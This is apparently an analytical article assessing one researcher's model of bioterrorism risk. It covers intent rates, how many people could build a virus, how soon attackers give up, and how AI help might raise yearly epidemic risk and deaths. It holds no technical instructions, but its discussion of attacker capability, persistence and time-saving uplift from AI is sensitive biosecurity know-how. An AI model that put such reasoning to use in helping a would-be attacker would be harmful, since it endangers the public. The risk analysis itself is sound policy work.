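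Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts with people whose views could, in an extreme form, justify an epidemic, including apocalyptic believers, people who hate humanity or want to end suffering by ending life, and radical environmentalists. He compared the sizes of online communities and guessed that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold such views. He then estimated how many of them support violence and how many of those act on it, using figures for jihadists, the far right and British environmental protesters. Finally, he guessed that 10% to 50% of the attacks would aim for a pandemic. Every step is weak. For example, many members of online groups devoted to misanthropy are presumably joking.

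The survey gave much higher numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Two answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try. At that rate, biology PhDs alone would make 150 attempts a year. He suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question and treats their answers as an upper limit.

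The estimates differ so much because each counts a different kind of event, and someone then has to guess how closely that event resembles an attempt to start an epidemic. That guess can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart, such as one in ten million and one in a billion.

The choice between the two rates in the last rows of the table has a large effect. If everyone in the baseline sum had the appendix's rate and all the other parameters stayed the same, there would be one capable attempt every 5,800 years, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall to about 0.003%, about a sixtieth of the result above.

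The rate for biology PhDs also looks high by Righetti's own standards. Six airline pilots are thought to have deliberately crashed, or tried to crash, their aircraft between 1970 and 2024, a rate of about 0.3 per million pilots a year. A pilot already has the skill and the means to do this, and needs only minutes. Righetti writes that attempts to start an epidemic should be at least ten times rarer than these crashes, but his figure for biology PhDs is also 0.3 per million. Cutting it to 0.03 would reduce the baseline risk by about 60%.

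### Attempts that nobody records

Righetti applies his intent rates to people who could succeed, though he derives them mostly from whole populations, in which nearly everyone who attempted an attack would fail. If the same rates hold for people who would fail, there should be two or three serious attempts worldwide each year, most of them by people without a science degree, but the public record contains far fewer.

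One explanation is that most attempts leave no public trace. Someone who works for a month and gives up may never come to anyone's attention. American state and local police do not have to report ideologically motivated plots that they have stopped, and may prefer not to publicise them. For ricin, the public record has about eight American incidents this century, or one every three years, but some specialists say that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the record misses at least 29 out of every 30 such people.

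The other explanation is that the rates are too high, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which is right. A security service could judge this better, since it knows about plots it stopped quietly. MI5's remark that many terrorists would love to have such weapons may rest on evidence of this kind, but MI5 gave no numbers.

Past rates may also be a poor guide because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no direct link to a group. News coverage of one biological attack could similarly inspire others. COVID-19, a good test of this idea, does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, though people acting alone may have reacted differently.

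### How many people have the skill

Experts disagree about capability almost as much as about intent. Olvera, who thinks attackers avoid biological weapons because the weapons work poorly, reports two estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. In one, Matt Sharkey, a researcher at RAND, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of them had the skills and equipment, and that about a third of those could work out the method for themselves, which left 6,000 to 10,000 people. Including the private sector could raise that figure by half or triple it.

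Michael Montague, who works at two small research organisations, began with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people that included technicians and industry scientists. He assumed that one in ten had the knowledge for the hardest step, one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough. These assumptions leave one person in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people.

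The two men disagreed mainly about how hard one step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Montague also treats his three conditions as unrelated. But a scientist with rare knowledge is more likely than average to work in a well-equipped laboratory and to have the seniority to use it alone, so Montague's figure is probably too low.

Righetti's figure of 22,000 biology PhDs is global. He assumes that the world has about 3.5 times as many as the United States, which would put roughly 6,300 in the United States, at the bottom of Sharkey's range. Scaling up Montague's estimate in the same way gives 140 to 245 people worldwide. With an intent rate of 0.3 per million, that group would produce at most one attempt every 14,000 years. The comparison is imperfect because Righetti assumes that attackers could pay for their own laboratory, while Montague's limit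 on unsupervised access concerns work in somebody else's laboratory.

None of these counts measures how many people would want to attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain very rare. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer. She added that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else has kept the number down.

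That is also a problem for the model. A world with many capable people and almost no intent would have about as few attacks as a world with few capable people and more intent. But AI would add little risk in the first world, where many people already have the skill, and a lot in the second.

### How soon attackers give up

Righetti estimates that roughly half of the people still trying to carry out an attack give up each time the effort doubles, so about 1/t of those who started are still trying after t months. The table compares this rule with two sets of real plots that Hadshar studied.

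| Still trying after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 13 plots with chemical, biological or similar weapons | 46% | 38% | 23% | 8% |
| 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives | 67% | 33% | 7% | 7% |

The plotters seem more persistent than his estimate suggests, and they might have continued for longer, because many stopped only when the police arrested them. But plots that people abandon out of boredom after a few weeks rarely become case studies, so the cases may overstate how persistent plotters are. As a rough check, he also looked at how quickly people give up diets and New Year's resolutions. The drop-out curves had a similar shape, though this is weak evidence.

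Persistence affects L, because people who keep trying are more likely to succeed, so he does not multiply by it separately. The forecasters thought that a science graduate had less than a 1% chance of making a virus after three months of work and about a 7% chance after a year. Since few would last a year, the overall chance comes to about 1%, and people who would work for at least six months account for 85% of it.

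An AI model would therefore increase the risk most by saving time. If it cut a year-long project to three months, the share of would-be attackers still working at the end would rise from 8% to 32%, even if nobody became more determined. An AI model that gave good advice but still left its user with a year of work would mostly help the few who would have persisted anyway.

### The scenario with AI help

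The main AI scenario assumes that models have passed two tests. To pass the first, they must enable ten more in every 100 science graduates to make a known virus within three months in a controlled trial. To pass the second, they must help people write attack plans that security experts judge satisfactory. Righetti assumes that developers and governments have added no new safeguards in response, to show what such safeguards would be worth.

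| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 | 981,000 | 75,000 (experts only) | 350,000 (experts only) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

He values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100bn. In a worse scenario, AI or another technology also helps people find new viruses that could cause an epidemic. The yearly chance then rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year because the epidemics are more severe.

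The trial of 153 novices described earlier suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not passed the first test. Hong and colleagues published the results in early 2026 and found no significant difference between the groups. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI is wide, from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. It narrowly excludes the ten-point improvement in the scenario. According to Transformer, participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial used separate tasks instead of a complete project, and it measured only capability.

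The scenario also changes intent. Righetti doubles R for science graduates and for the third group, assuming that more people will try something once they know it is likely to work. He leaves biology PhDs at 0.3 per million. Using the same sum as before, the scenario gives a yearly risk of 1.8%, or 1.0% if intent does not change. (His own 1.05% is lower than 1.8% for the same reason that 0.15% is lower than 0.2%.) So a guess about how people will react to better tools contributes over 40% of the risk in the scenario. The likely attackers also change, with science graduates accounting for about 30% of expected attempts in the baseline and about three-quarters in the scenario.

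It is reasonable to guess that R would rise. If a science graduate's chance of success rises from 1% to 11%, the threshold for acting in the crime model falls to an eleventh of its former level. Doubling R means assuming that twice as many people have a wish strong enough to pass the lower threshold as passed the old one. The true factor could be much higher than two or barely above one, because nobody knows how the strength of such wishes is distributed.

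The increase could also be small if, as Olvera argues, AI helps with other weapons too, since attackers might choose those instead. Righetti suggests that many people would abandon a biological project because easier attacks are available. But in his model, deaths exceed 100,000 a year if science graduates' success rate rises to 10% and their intent rises to one per million. Deaths stay below 10,000 if only the success rate rises, and below 33,000 if only intent does. A test that measures only what an AI model can teach would miss a rise in intent.

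### What the reviewers add

The reviewers in the table were six specialists and five superforecasters who gave their own estimates in March and April 2025. Their medians are similar to Righetti's in the baseline but lower in the AI scenario, mainly because the experts expected AI to make fewer people capable of an attack than he did. The superforecasters, however, put the rate of intent among science graduates about three times higher than his estimate.

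The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it appears. They had read a draft with his reasoning and filled in an interactive version of his model, so they may have stayed close to his numbers. Individual answers varied widely, and some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

The larger Forecasting Research Institute survey avoids part of this problem, because its respondents had not seen his estimates. On the most comparable question, their median estimate of the yearly risk was about 0.3%, rising to about 2% with more capable AI. These figures are roughly twice his, perhaps because they also cover laboratory accidents. Both groups answered before the Palm Springs bombing and before any of the 2026 models existed.

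### Whether the model counts people who want money

These numbers can include very few people with a profit motive. The survey question was about people who intend to kill more than 10,000 others. The estimate from beliefs leaves out anyone without an ideology, which is one reason Righetti thinks it is too low. He also excludes people who only threaten to release a disease, so extortionists do not count. Careless businesses like the one in Reedley do not count either. Somebody who started an epidemic to profit from falling share prices would count in principle, but none of his sources gives a rate for such people.

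The main exception is the career motive. He considers four past cases close comparisons: Ivins, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski, one of Aum's scientists and one of the Columbine school shooters. If prosecutors were right, Ivins acted partly to protect his job.

The no-profit argument therefore gives little reason to lower the estimate. Most of the people the estimate is based on already wanted something other than money, and Righetti treats them as extremely rare. The baseline assumes that only about one capable person in 17m tries each year. The claim that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic is consistent with the model, unless it means that the true rate is well below that. A sceptic could make a good case for a much lower rate from assassination plots or from the appendix, but that case would be about how rare murderous wishes are rather than about profit.

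The no-profit argument does matter for attacks motivated by money, which the model leaves out. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one capable person in a million each year came to believe he could make money from an epidemic and acted on it. With 171,000 capable people, that would add 0.17 attempts a year, about 17 times the baseline. Far more people want money than want mass death, so even a slight chance of profit could lead to more attempts than all the motives in the model combined. The model's estimate is reasonable only if premise 2 of the no-profit argument holds for nearly everyone with the skill. The most likely exception is the bet on falling markets described earlier.
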